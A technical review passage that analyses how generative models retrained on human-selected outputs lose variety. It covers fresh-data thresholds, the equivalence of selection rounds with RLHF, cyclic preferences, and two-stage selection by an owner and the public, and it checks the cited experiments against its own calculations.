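The individual pictures did not get worse, and precision, a measure of how many generated images resemble real ones, went up. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better), rose sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of this rise to the lopsided mixture of classes rather than to poorer images. Someone who looked only at single pictures from the last model could easily have missed the collapse.

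The published curve shows only one run because 20 rounds of retraining took about 22 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. But other teams have obtained the same result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), which is mainly about dishonest choosers, also ran the loop with honest ones on CIFAR-10 and got more and more airplanes. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up of Ferbach and colleagues with rewards for one or more classes. With a single reward, the entropy of the classes ended at 0.032, compared with 2.3 for ten equally common classes. An entropy of 0.032 means that one class made up at least about 99.5% of the images.

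Variety within classes was also low with one reward, at 0.05, compared with 0.85 when five rewards alternated. Part of the reason may be that a classifier gives some airplanes higher confidence scores than others, so they do not tie for the best reward and selection continues among them.

These experiments support using the idealised theory for real networks, at least over a few rounds. They do not test whether people choose as the theory assumes, because a formula made every choice.

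### Rounds of selection as a weaker and weaker penalty

With very large pools, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(x)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the output distribution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)).

RLHF has a solution of the same form. Its penalty for moving away from the original model is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If training succeeds perfectly, the resulting distribution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β). The two formulas agree when β = 1/t, so Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds of large-pool selection are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. Two rounds correspond to β = 0.5 and ten rounds to β = 0.1. The equivalent penalty gets weaker with every round and approaches zero.

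According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. By the equivalence, if the reward in RLHF comes from the same people's choices, one ordinary training run moves a model as far as 10 to 100 generations of large-pool selection would. A model that has gone through RLHF may therefore have lost much of its variety before users choose among its outputs.

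For small pools, the match is only approximate. In the example with a reward gap of 1, three rounds of selecting from pairs have the same effect as RLHF with β of about 0.67, twice the 1/3 that applies to very large pools. Falahati and colleagues (2026) show that as the pool size K grows, the gap between the selection weights of finite and infinite pools shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of √(log K / K).

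### A divided public and a mild preference

The theorems assume a single reward. The next two cases, which are this report's own calculations, show what can go wrong when many people choose.

Two hypothetical groups of users compare outputs A and B. In the divided group, 60% of users always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the mild group, every user slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time. A wins 60% of the comparisons in both groups, so a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry reward finds the same gap between A and B for each group, log 1.5 or about 0.41. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for the missing information about who made each comparison.

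Now suppose an owner uses the fitted reward to select from very large pools. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. After 12 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of about 130, and an even split has become 99.2% A and 0.8% B. As a result, 40% of users in the divided group almost never get what they want, and the mild group loses variety that nobody minded having. Slocum and colleagues describe the same effect in RLHF. A writer may hardly care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, but the trained model will use one nearly every time. They calculate that with β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference leads the model to choose the favourite 99.9999% of the time.

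Losing variety can also make a model less useful. Slocum and colleagues consider a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the answer, a model that has stopped using them will fail no matter how many solutions it generates.

Still, a strong pull towards the majority is sometimes right. If the minority's 40% are mistakes, raising the majority's share from 60% to 99% corrects them, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But the fitted reward does not distinguish such mistakes from real differences in taste.

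Users who pick the winners themselves can do better than the fitted reward, but only if they see more than two outputs at a time. With pairs, the two groups still have the same effect, raising A from 50% to 92.6% in 12 rounds and eventually to 100%. With larger pools, the mild group still drives out B, but the divided group does not, because its members take their favourite whenever the pool contains it. For this group, the shares settle at 80% A and 20% B with three outputs per pool, at about 68% and 32% with four, and at 60% and 40% with very large pools, matching the split in the public.

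A minority's favourite, B, can survive repeated selection if the minority makes up more than 1/K of the choosers. When B is very rare, the chance that a pool of K outputs contains it is about K times B's share, and B then wins if the chooser belongs to the minority. Each round therefore multiplies B's share by about K times the minority's size. For a minority of 40%, the multiplier is 0.8 with pairs, so B dies out, and 1.6 with pools of four, so B recovers. In a grid of four pictures, a minority with firm tastes must be larger than 25% to keep its favourite in the loop. An owner who replaces these users with one fitted reward removes this protection.

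### Tastes that go round in a circle

If majorities in a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can represent those preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle, and that cycles arise under mild conditions.

The convergence theorem has nothing to say here, as there is no best output to converge to. The pairwise update itself still works, because it needs only the probability that one output beats another. If the winner of each comparison is certain, the share of A changes in one round to

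p_A · (1 + p_B − p_C),

and the shares of B and C change in the same way. A grows when there is more of B, which it beats, than of C, which beats it. At one third each, nothing changes.

Any other starting mix of all three outputs moves away from this balance. Starting from 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, the lead passes from one output to the next, and each lead is larger than the last. C peaks at 45% in round 5, B at 55% in round 9, A at 72% in round 13 and C again at 91% in round 18.

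The spiral goes outward because each round lowers the product of the three shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. A round multiplies this product by the growth factors of A, B and C, which always add up to 3. Three positive numbers that add up to 3 have a product below 1 unless each of them equals 1.

Mathematicians studied this map long before generative models existed, as a description of inheritance in which each child has the type of one of its parents. In the loop, the two outputs in a pool are the parents and the winner is the child. According to the review *Quadratic Stochastic Operators* (Ganikhodzhaev and Rozikov, 2009), if a balance point like this exists and is isolated, the shares never converge from any other start with all the outputs present. They move towards the edge, where at least one output's share is close to zero. Stanisław Ulam had conjectured from numerical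 calculations that the long-run averages of the shares would still settle in such systems. Zakharevich disproved this in the 1970s with the same cyclic map, which some authors now call the Stein-Ulam spiral, according to *On a family of non-Volterra quadratic operators acting on a simplex* (2026).

Less decisive preferences slow the spiral but don't reverse it. If each favourite wins two thirds of the time, as in the earlier example of three equal groups with different rankings, one turn near the balance point takes about 33 rounds instead of 12, and the distance from balance grows by about 80% per turn instead of more than fivefold. But if those three groups choose from very large pools, each user finds a personal favourite, and the shares go to one third each in a single round and stay there.

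With finite training data, the spiral would probably not last. In the example with certain winners, A falls to about 0.03% in round 22. A training set of 2,500 images, the size used in the airplane experiment, would then contain no A about half the time. Once A is gone, the model ends up producing only B, because B always beats C.

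## How much fresh human data holds the loop in place

Developers can hold a closed loop back by adding fresh human data in each round. Suppose a share α of every training set is fresh and the rest consists of selected outputs. With perfect learning, the next model is

p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H_t(x),

where p_ref, the reference distribution, is the distribution of the fresh data. This is called the mixed update, and setting α to 0 gives the closed loop again.

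"Fresh" refers to the data's source, so the data can be old. The reference distribution never changes, so developers could use the same archive of human photographs in every round. Ferbach and colleagues also allow outputs saved from the first model to serve as the reference data.

As long as the fraction of fresh data, α, is above zero, no kind of output in the fresh data disappears, because its share of the model's outputs cannot fall below α times its share of the fresh data. With 10% fresh data, a style that makes up 1% of human pictures will make up at least 0.1% of the model's outputs, however much the choosers dislike it. It is harder to say how large a share the choosers' favourites can reach.

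If nobody selects outputs, a loop that starts near the best-fitting model returns to it. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for any share of synthetic data, provided the best-fitting model is close enough to the real data. With selection, the loop cannot settle at the reference distribution unless all outputs have the same reward, because selection moves it away again in every round.

### Higher reward within a limited distance

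Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the ratio of selected to fresh data in the mixture. With one selected output for every five fresh examples, λ is 0.2 and the fresh share, α = 1/(1 + λ), is 83.3%. They prove two results for loops whose first model matches the reference distribution.

The first result says that the average number of raffle tickets per output stays above its starting value in every later round:

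E_t[e^r] ≥ E_ref[e^r] + (λ/(1 + λ)^3) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[e^r] / e^r*.

If two outputs start out equally common and their rewards differ by 1, with pools of four and λ = 0.2, the starting average is 1.859 tickets. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.024 tickets, and the actual gain levels off at 0.060. The better output's share rises from 50% to 53.5% and stays there, but in a closed loop it would rise to 100%.

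The second result limits how far the model can move. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the reference distribution is never more than

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

For pools of four, λ must be below 1/3, so selected outputs must make up less than 25% of the training set. At λ = 0.2, the bound is 0.92 nats (units of divergence measured with the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

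The proof shows that no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as common as it is in the reference distribution. Suppose this holds in some round. Selection can multiply an output's share by at most 4, the pool size, and selected outputs fill one sixth of the next training set, so they contribute at most 1/6 × 4 × 2.5 = 10/6 of the output's reference share. The fresh data contribute another 5/6, which brings the total to at most 2.5, so the bound also holds in the next round.

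Hsu and colleagues took 12% of their image generator's training data from JourneyDB. They did not train it in a loop, but in a loop with 12% selected data and pools of four, no picture could ever become more than 1.7 times as common as it is in the fresh data.

The bound does not depend on what the choosers like, so it is often far too pessimistic. In the example with two outputs, the divergence ends at about 0.002 nats, while the bound is 0.92.

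### One resting point, whatever the start

A bounded loop might never settle, but Zhao and colleagues show that it approaches a single final distribution from any starting model if the fresh share α is above 1 − 1/K. Each round shrinks its total variation distance from that distribution to at most K(1 − α) times the previous value. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With pools of four and 83.3% fresh data, the factor is 2/3, so less than 2% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds.

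This threshold is the same as Ferbach and colleagues', since λ < 1/(K − 1) and α > 1 − 1/K are the same condition. The symbols are easy to confuse because λ is a ratio that grows with the selected data, while α is a share that grows with the fresh data. A note in Zhao and colleagues' paper mistakenly equates α with λ/(1 + λ), which is the selected share, but a later remark uses the correct conversion, α = 1/(1 + λ).

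Zhao and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on the pool size and on whether there is any fresh data:

| Pool | No fresh data | Some fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Only the best outputs remain; unstable | One final distribution if α > 1 − 1/K; stable |
| Infinitely large | Only the best outputs remain; unstable | One final distribution, with an explicit formula, under a weaker condition on α; stable |

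"Unstable" refers to the sensitivity described in the previous section, where a reward gap of 0.01 eventually turned an even split into 100% for one output. Fresh data removes this sensitivity. If no reward changes by more than η, the output distribution in any round changes by at most ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α). With pools of four, 83.3% fresh data and η = 0.01, this limit is half a percentage point, and the even split moves by 0.04 percentage points.

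*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* reports that enough fresh data also leads to a single long-run outcome when people's tastes change along with the model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports the same result when models learn from each other's outputs.

### Below the threshold

The condition requires more than 50% fresh data for pairs, more than 75% for pools of four, and more than 95% for pools of 20. Zhao and colleagues do not settle whether loops with finite pools still converge with less fresh data.

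If there are only two levels of reward and the fresh data includes both better and worse outputs, the loop moves steadily towards a single mix of the two for any positive α. The better output's share among the winners rises with its share in the pool, but by less and less, so the curve that gives its next share for each current share bends downwards. The fresh data keeps the next share above the current one when the current share is 0%, and below it when the current share is 100%. The two are therefore equal at exactly one point in between.

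The table gives these resting points for pools of four in two cases. In the first, the better output's reward is higher by 1, and it makes up half of the fresh data. In the second, the better output makes up one millionth of the fresh data but is selected every time it appears in a pool.

| Fresh share | Better output, 50% of fresh data | Certain winner, 0.0001% of fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 53.5% | 0.00025% |
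| 75% | 55.7% | 0.07% |
| 70% | 57.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 46% |
| 25% | 79.9% | 75% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 90% |

The 75% threshold matters for the rare output but not for the common one. While the rare output's share is small, each round multiplies it by almost 4(1 − α). Above 75% fresh data this factor is less than 1, and the output stays rare. Below 75% it exceeds 1, and the output grows until it fills a sizeable part of every pool, however rare it was at first. The loop therefore converges in these examples even below the threshold, but a developer needs 75% fresh data to be sure that no rare favourite takes over.

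That assurance covers the worst case, in which the favourite always wins, and less fresh data is enough when preferences are milder. The proof of the divergence bound uses K only as an upper limit on the selection weight, so a lower limit can replace it. If choosers never prefer one output to another by more than three to one, the weight in a pool of four cannot exceed 2, and 50% fresh data is enough. Under the same condition, 33% is enough for pairs and 67% for very large pools.

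The threshold 1 − 1/K approaches 100% as pools grow, yet Zhao and colleagues prove that with infinitely large pools, any positive share of fresh data leads to convergence if the best outputs have positive probability in that data. The results differ because the finite-pool condition has to hold for every possible reward, including extreme ones, while the infinite-pool theorem assumes that rewards have a finite maximum. Zhao and colleagues list the true effect of pool size as an open question.

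Zhao and colleagues require a larger share of fresh data when that data contains outputs ever closer to the best reward but practically none that reach it. An older theory by the mathematician John Kingman covers loops that fall short of this requirement. He studied a population in which some individuals mutate, with a new fitness drawn from a fixed distribution, while the others reproduce in proportion to their fitness. This is the mixed update for infinitely large pools, with mutants in place of fresh data and fitness in place of raffle tickets. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (2012) recounts Kingman's result that the distribution of fitness always converges. When selection outweighs mutation, however, a positive share of the population concentrates at the highest fitness, an effect called condensation.

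For example, suppose ticket counts range from zero to some maximum, and the density of human data falls steadily to zero at that maximum. Condensation begins when the fresh share drops below 50%. With 25% fresh data, half of the model's outputs crowd around the maximum, where the human data contain almost nothing.

### Experiments with mixed data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their experiment with eight clusters of points, using equal amounts of real and selected data. Because the choosers compared pairs, the guarantee holds only when the fresh share is above 50%, so this mix falls just outside it. The model kept all the clusters but put more points in the favoured one. If that cluster won every comparison, its share would settle at 35%, up from 12.5%.

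A second test used the CIFAR-10 photographs and rewarded pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised them, whatever their class. This favoured some classes because the classifier was more confident about them than others. When the model trained only on winning pictures, the shares of the ten classes became increasingly unequal over 20 rounds. With two thirds fresh data (λ = 1/2), the shares stayed roughly equal, while average confidence rose and then levelled off. The Fréchet inception distance stayed near 5, compared with more than 70 at the end of the run without real data.

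The run's pool size is unknown, so its results don't show that the thresholds are too strict. Choosing 2,500 winners from 50,000 generated images suggests pools of 20 if each image went into one pool. The guarantee would then require 95% fresh data, far more than the 67% used. But the simulation could have drawn 2,500 pairs instead, and with pairs the run would be well within the guarantee. The reported number of winners also doesn't match the data mix. At λ = 1/2, the 50,000 real training images call for 25,000 winners, not 2,500, and 25,000 is the number of pairs that 50,000 generated images would form.

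Selection in this test was also weak, because confidence differs only modestly between classes. Ferbach and colleagues did not report a mixed run with the airplane reward, which had driven out the other nine classes. Under the mixed update, two thirds fresh data would bring airplanes to about 17% with selection from pairs and 40% with selection from pools of 20, compared with 10% in the real data. All ten classes would survive, but the bias would remain for as long as the same choosers kept selecting.

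### Keeping old data

The mixed update replaces the selected outputs in every round, but many developers instead add new data to what they already have. This makes a large difference when nobody selects the outputs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* describes a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that, in a linear regression model, test error grows steadily from one generation to the next if new data replace the old, but stays bounded if they accumulate. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan et al. (2025) examined a middle case, in which data accumulate but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size, and found that performance worsened gradually rather than explosively.

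Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and another that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Ott reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since a model that stops improving doesn't necessarily get worse with each generation.

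Selection strengthens the case that keeping earlier data "merely delays" the change. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without selection and with unlimited data, a model trained on a fixed mixture of all earlier generations stops changing, but a model trained on an archive that grows only with winners never does. Suppose the archive begins with one batch of human pictures, half of them paintings, and every round adds a batch of winners of the same size. Users again compare pairs and prefer paintings three to one.

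After ten rounds, paintings make up 74% of the archive, compared with 99.8% in the closed loop. They reach about 89% after 100 rounds and about 96% after 1,000. Each new batch changes the archive less as the archive grows, but the human share also keeps falling, to 1 in 11 after ten rounds and 1 in 1,001 after 1,000. Nothing reverses this trend, so the archive still ends up with paintings only.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) builds the same dilution into its experiments, in which the share of real data falls from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and about 15% over six stages. It cites Meta's first three LLaMA models, which were trained on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, as evidence that training sets grow. Faster growth speeds up the dilution. If winners double the archive in every round, paintings reach 94% after ten rounds instead of 74%.

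Human data therefore has to remain a constant share of the training set, either because people keep producing more or because developers give the old data more weight. Just keeping the original data is not enough. If every new batch contains the same fresh share α, the archive of paintings and photographs moves towards the same resting point as under the mixed update, but more slowly.

### Finding human data

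Maintaining a fixed share of human data gets harder as training sets grow. Xie and Hu write that the pool of available training data is steadily shrinking, but give no figure. Developers can keep the share up by reusing old data, at least in the idealised theory, where the reference distribution never changes. But an archive from 2020 contains nothing about later events, and a finite collection repeated many times represents rare outputs less well than the unlimited supply the theorems assume.

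In newer material, human work can be hard to tell from machine output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* starts from the premise that the internet is filling up with synthetic content indistinguishable from real data. Xie and Hu are more hopeful and list watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model's outputs, among the countermeasures. A watermark helps only if the company that made the model added it and later editing has not destroyed it. Many texts also come from both people and models. For example, the model-processed biomedical abstracts that Liapis and Panagopoulos mention presumably began as human work.

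Even with a good detector, the true share of fresh human data is lower than it appears. Suppose half of the material a developer collects comes from models, and a detector removes 90% of it, along with 10% of the human material by mistake. Of what remains, 90% is human. A developer who fills 80% of each training set with this material has only 72% fresh data, which is below the threshold for pools of four. The remaining model outputs are also a selected sample, because users chose to post them and the detector passed the ones that looked most human.

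## When the owner selects first and the public second

The loops described so far have one selection per round, but a commercial model's outputs often have to pass two, the owner's before training and the public's after release. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues put both into one loop and ask whose preferences the model ends up with when the owner's reward, r_O, differs from the public's, r_P.

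### One round

A round of two-stage selection has four steps:

1. The owner draws pools of outputs and picks a winner from each according to r_O.
2. The owner trains the model on these winners and releases it.
3. Users see pools of outputs from the released model and pick a winner from each according to r_P.
4. The users' picks join the dataset for the next round.

Let m_t be the output distribution of the released model and d_t the distribution of the users' picks. With perfect learning,

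m_t(x) = p_t(x) · H_O(x)

d_t(x) = m_t(x) · H_P(x).

H_O and H_P are the selection weights of the owner and the public. The competing outputs in H_O come from p_t, but those in H_P come from m_t, because users see only the released model's outputs.

Suppose a model makes paintings and photographs equally often, the owner prefers paintings three to one, and users prefer photographs three to one. If both sides choose from pairs, the owner's selection raises the share of paintings from 50% to 62.5%, and the users' selection lowers it to 50.8%. The users don't fully reverse the owner's effect because only pairs with one picture of each kind can change the shares, and these make up 50% of the owner's pairs but 47% of the users'. If both sides choose from very large pools instead, the owner raises the share of paintings to 75% and the users bring it back to 50%.

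### Three long-run outcomes

Falahati and colleagues state a theorem for each of three cases, which differ in how far the two sides agree on the best outputs.

If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model ends up producing only those. The paper's name for this is consensus collapse. Ferbach and colleagues found the same outcome for a single chooser, but it happens faster with two. If the two rewards are identical and the pools are very large, each round has the effect of two rounds with a single chooser.

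If the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, only the overlap remains. Suppose the owner likes watercolours and oil paintings best, and the public likes oil paintings and photographs best. The loop then removes watercolours and photographs, although each is a top choice for one side. Falahati and colleagues call this a compromise on shared optima and a "lowest common denominator".

If the owner and the public have no favourites in common, the theorem shows that the model ends up producing only those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best. Suppose the owner likes watercolours and oil paintings equally, while the public likes photographs best but prefers oil paintings to watercolours. The model ends up producing only oil paintings. The paper's term for this is asymmetric refinement, because the owner decides what can survive and the public only narrows it further.

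Falahati and colleagues also prove that such a loop cannot keep outputs varied, give both sides equal influence and produce a result independent of the starting model all at once. They also prove that neither side gains by misreporting its preferences.

The results for shared and overlapping favourites are easy to confirm if the users' picks supply the next round. Neither selection can give an output that both sides rate highest, alone or tied, a lower weight than a rival. Any rival outside the overlap is below the maximum for at least one side, so its probability falls relative to the shared favourite's in every round. With a finite number of possible outputs, the probabilities of all such rivals tend to zero for any pool size. Asymmetric refinement is harder to derive because no output ranks highest in both selections.

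### What the owner chooses from next

The published equations leave open which outputs the owner draws in the next round, and the result depends on it.

If the owner draws from the released model, so that p_{t+1} = m_t, the users' picks never return to the loop and the public has no effect. The loop ends with all of the owner's favourites in their original proportions. In the example, the photographs vanish, but watercolours and oil paintings both stay, even though the public prefers the oils.

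Now suppose the owner draws from the users' picks, so that p_{t+1} = d_t. With very large pools, the owner's selection multiplies each output's probability by e^r_O(x) and the public's multiplies it by e^r_P(x), apart from rescaling. After t rounds, the distribution is proportional to

p_0(x) · e^(t(r_O(x) + r_P(x))).

When the loop draws from the users' picks, it therefore acts like a single chooser whose reward is the sum of r_O and r_P, and the outputs with the highest sum win. The public's taste now decides between the owner's favourites, as the theorem requires. But the loop can also leave those favourites, because an output can make up for a lower r_O with a higher r_P. Drawing from the released model instead keeps the loop within the owner's favourites, but the public then has no influence on which of them win.

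The sum is also symmetric between owner and public. Multiplying by e^r_O and e^r_P gives the same result in either order, so with very large pools it makes no difference in the long run who selects first. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Falahati (2026) concludes instead that the order of selection "plays a critical role" and that one side's preferences can come to dominate. That can hold only if the two selections differ in something besides order, such as strength, or if the pools or samples are small.

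### A compromise that beats both favourites

A small example shows how much is at stake. It is this report's own calculation, as are the others in this section unless a source is named, and it assumes unlimited data and perfect learning. A model produces three outputs:

| Output | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

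A is the owner's only favourite and B is the public's, so this is a case of asymmetric refinement. If the users' picks supply the next round, C wins, even though A should win under asymmetric refinement. When the outputs start in equal shares and the pools are very large, C makes up 48% of the outputs after one round, 91% after five and 99.5% after ten.

C also wins if both sides choose from pairs. Even when nearly every output is an A, C's share grows by 24% a round. The owner's selection cuts that share by 10%, and the public's then raises it by 38%.

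In practice, developers may train on a mixture of outputs that users have selected and outputs that come straight from the released model. Suppose the users' picks make up a fixed share of what the owner draws from. With very large pools, A drives out C if that share is below 18%, and C drives out A if it is above 33%. Between these limits, each output grows when it is rare, so both survive. The public can therefore pull the model away from the owner's favourite even if users did not select most of the material.

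Compromise outputs do less well under mixed selection, where one randomly drawn chooser selects each training example, so the two weights are averaged instead of multiplied. With very large pools, C beats A and B under two-stage selection if it is worth more than 0.5 to each side. Under mixed selection with even odds, it has to be worth more than 0.62. A compromise worth 0.6 to both sides would therefore take over the two-stage loop but disappear from the mixed one, leaving A and B with half the outputs each. Falahati and colleagues' main theorem on mixed selection, in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, assumes that no output other than the two sides' near-favourites keeps gaining share. They advise treating any exception, such as a strong compromise, as a further group of surviving outputs.

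### How much stronger the owner must be

The owner can still get A if its selection is strong enough. Suppose the owner selects as if all its rewards were s times as large. With very large pools, A then scores s per round and C scores 0.8s + 0.8, so A wins only if s is greater than 4. At s = 5, starting from equal shares, A needs about 23 rounds to reach 99%.

The owner could well have such an advantage. An owner who filters five times before each release has s = 5. An owner who trains by RLHF instead of picking winners would have an s between 10 and 100 at the usual penalty strengths, if the rewards are on the same scale. The theorem's outcome may therefore be realistic for many commercial models, but it would come from the owner's strength, and the owner would have the same advantage if the public chose first.

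However, no finite strength is enough for every set of outputs. An output worth 0.99 to the owner and 0.8 to the public beats A when s is below 80. When outputs vary continuously, some output nearly always gives the owner slightly less and raises the public's reward by more. Suppose the owner wants answers of 100 words and the public wants 200, and each reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal length. If the two selections are equally strong, answers will be 150 words long. If the owner's selection is four times as strong, they will be 120 words, and at 99 times they will still be 101, whereas asymmetric refinement would give exactly 100.

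If the owner instead deletes outputs, the public cannot choose them. If A, B and C are equally common and the owner keeps only the best tenth of the outputs, every remaining output is an A, and the public has no B or C to choose. A hard filter can therefore produce the theorem's outcome in a single round.

Even this result depends on how common each output is. Suppose A makes up only 5% of the outputs, and B and C share the rest equally. The owner's best tenth then consists of A and C in equal parts. If the public keeps its best quarter of those, it takes only C, and the owner's favourite is permanently lost. A strict owner can therefore lose its favourite by letting through a second choice that the public likes better.

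### Two outputs and opposite tastes

Without a compromise output, the order of selection can matter, but only a little. Suppose there are just two outputs, A and B. The owner's reward is higher for A by 1, and the public's is higher for B by 1. With very large pools, the two selections cancel out, so the shares after each full round equal their starting values, and if A starts at 10%, it ends every round at 10%.

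If the owner and the public both choose from pairs, the loop always ends with a single output, except at one unstable balance point. A rare output is nearly always paired with the common one. The side that prefers the rare output multiplies its share by 1.46, and the other side multiplies it by 0.54. The product is 0.79, so the rare output loses about 21% of its share per round, whichever side prefers it. This loss mostly favours the output that is more common at the start.

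The owner gains a small advantage by going first. The table shows the share of A, the owner's favourite, after each number of full rounds:

| Start and order | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 50%, owner first | 60% | 81% | 97% |
| A at 50%, public first | 40% | 19% | 3% |
| A at 40%, owner first | 33% | 17% | 4% |

The tipping point is the starting share of A, below 50%, that the owner's selection raises to equally far above 50%. The owner and the public then see the same number of pairs with one output of each kind, so the public's selection cancels the owner's. For a reward gap of 1, the tipping point is 44.3%, which the owner's selection raises to 55.7%. A takes over if it starts above 44.3%, and B takes over if A starts below that. If the public selects first, A must start above 55.7% to take over.

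The owner's advantage is thus worth a few percentage points at the start and decides the outcome only when the two outputs are almost equally common. It amounts to one extra selection, because the owner and the public alternate after that. A loop in which the public goes first is the same sequence without the owner's first selection.

With pools of four, the tipping point drops to 41.0%, so the owner can win with a slightly smaller starting share. But the process is also slower, because a rare output loses about 17% of its share per round instead of 21%. The loss falls to about 9% with pools of ten and approaches zero as the pools grow.

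Mixed selection protects a rare output much better than two-stage selection does. When pools are very large and the owner and the public are equally likely to choose, the owner's weight for a rare A is 2.72 and the public's is 0.37, which average 1.54. A's share therefore grows while A is rare, and the two outputs settle at 50% each. Under two-stage selection, the same weights multiply to 1, so A's share does not grow when A is rare.

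### The experiment with circles

Falahati and colleagues tested their three outcomes on points in a plane. The owner and the public each have a circle of radius 1. Each assigns a reward of 1 to points inside its circle and −2 times the distance to the circle's edge to points outside. The dataset starts with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selects 100 points from the dataset and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. The model generates 200 new points, and the public selects 50 of these, which join all the earlier data in the dataset that the owner selects from in the next round.

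The results agreed with all three theorems. When the circles coincided, the points gathered inside them. When the centres were 1.5 apart, the points gathered in the overlap, which covers about 14% of each circle. When the centres were 3 apart and the circles did not touch, the points first moved to the owner's circle and then towards the part the public liked best. The owner stayed highly satisfied, while the public's satisfaction remained limited.

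For separate circles, however, the theorem and the simple sum of rewards predict much the same picture, so these runs do not test one against the other. If the owner's centre is at 0 and the public's is at 3 on a horizontal line, the highest sum is −1. Two points reach it, one at 1 on the edge of the owner's circle and one at 2 on the edge of the public's. Between the circles the sum is only −2, so there is no good compromise like output C. If the owner's selection is even slightly stronger than the public's, the point at 1 scores higher. Asymmetric refinement also puts the model there, on the part of the owner's circle closest to the public's.

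The two predictions would differ if the rewards had no flat top. If each side's reward fell with the square of the distance from its centre, the highest sum would be halfway between the centres, at 1.5, while the theorem would put the model at the owner's centre. Falahati and colleagues used such rewards in their experiments with mixed selection. The model kept two separate clusters when the centres were far apart and merged them into a compromise when the centres were less than about 2 apart. In a two-stage loop with equal strengths and large pools, the sum of the rewards would lead the model to the halfway point at any distance.

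If the two selections had been equally strong, the sum alone would have left the two edges tied, so something in the experiment must have favoured the owner. One possibility is the owner's selection ratio. The owner keeps 100 of at least 1,000 points, which is 10% at first and, if it chooses from the whole dataset, under 2% by the last round. The public keeps 50 of 200, or 25%. If each point can be selected only once, the public can raise the share of any kind of point at most fourfold in a round, while the owner can raise it up to tenfold at first and almost sixtyfold by the end. This difference could easily break the tie in the owner's favour.

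The ratio matters much less if the same point can be selected repeatedly. Each selection is then a separate draw with the same probabilities, so drawing more times from the same points does not change the average result. The result then depends mainly on how sharply each side chooses. The paper gives a temperature of 0.5 for the owner, which doubles the effect of its rewards, and gives none for the public. If the public's temperature was 1, the owner's selection was twice as strong as the public's.

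The owner gains a further advantage, this time from going first, because the model generates few points. At a temperature of 0.5, the owner is about 400 times as likely to select a point inside its own circle as a point one unit beyond the edge, where the public's circle begins. In the first round, if the owner can select the same point more than once, only about one in 5,400 of its picks would lie in the public's circle. A model that copied these picks perfectly would have a 96% chance of generating 200 points with none in the public's circle, leaving the public none there to select.

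The same thing could happen to a real model if the owner makes an output so rare that users never see it. That would take far stronger selection, though, because a popular model produces millions of outputs. An output with a share of one in 5,400 would still appear about 185 times per million.

The sum formula should otherwise suit this experiment, since it holds for very large pools and the owner chooses from at least 1,000 points. In a simulation with a single chooser, Falahati and colleagues found that pools of 256, 512 and 1,024 outputs gave almost the same results, while the model changed more slowly with pools of 16 and 32.

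### The experiment with sentence length

In the second experiment, the owner and the public preferred texts of different lengths. Falahati and colleagues started with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The owner selected 1,000 of them, and the team trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on those for two passes. The model then generated 2,000 responses, of which the public selected 1,000. The results include average lengths for the owner's and the public's stages of training.

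The main text and the caption of the figure with the results give different target lengths for two of the three scenarios:

| Scenario | Targets in the text | Targets in the caption | Average length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste | Both 4 words | Both 4 words | 4 words |
| Overlapping tastes | Owner 2–4, public 4–6 | Owner 1–3, public 3–5 | About 3–4 words |
| Separate tastes | Owner 1–3, public 5–6 | Owner 3–4, public 5–6 | About 4 words |

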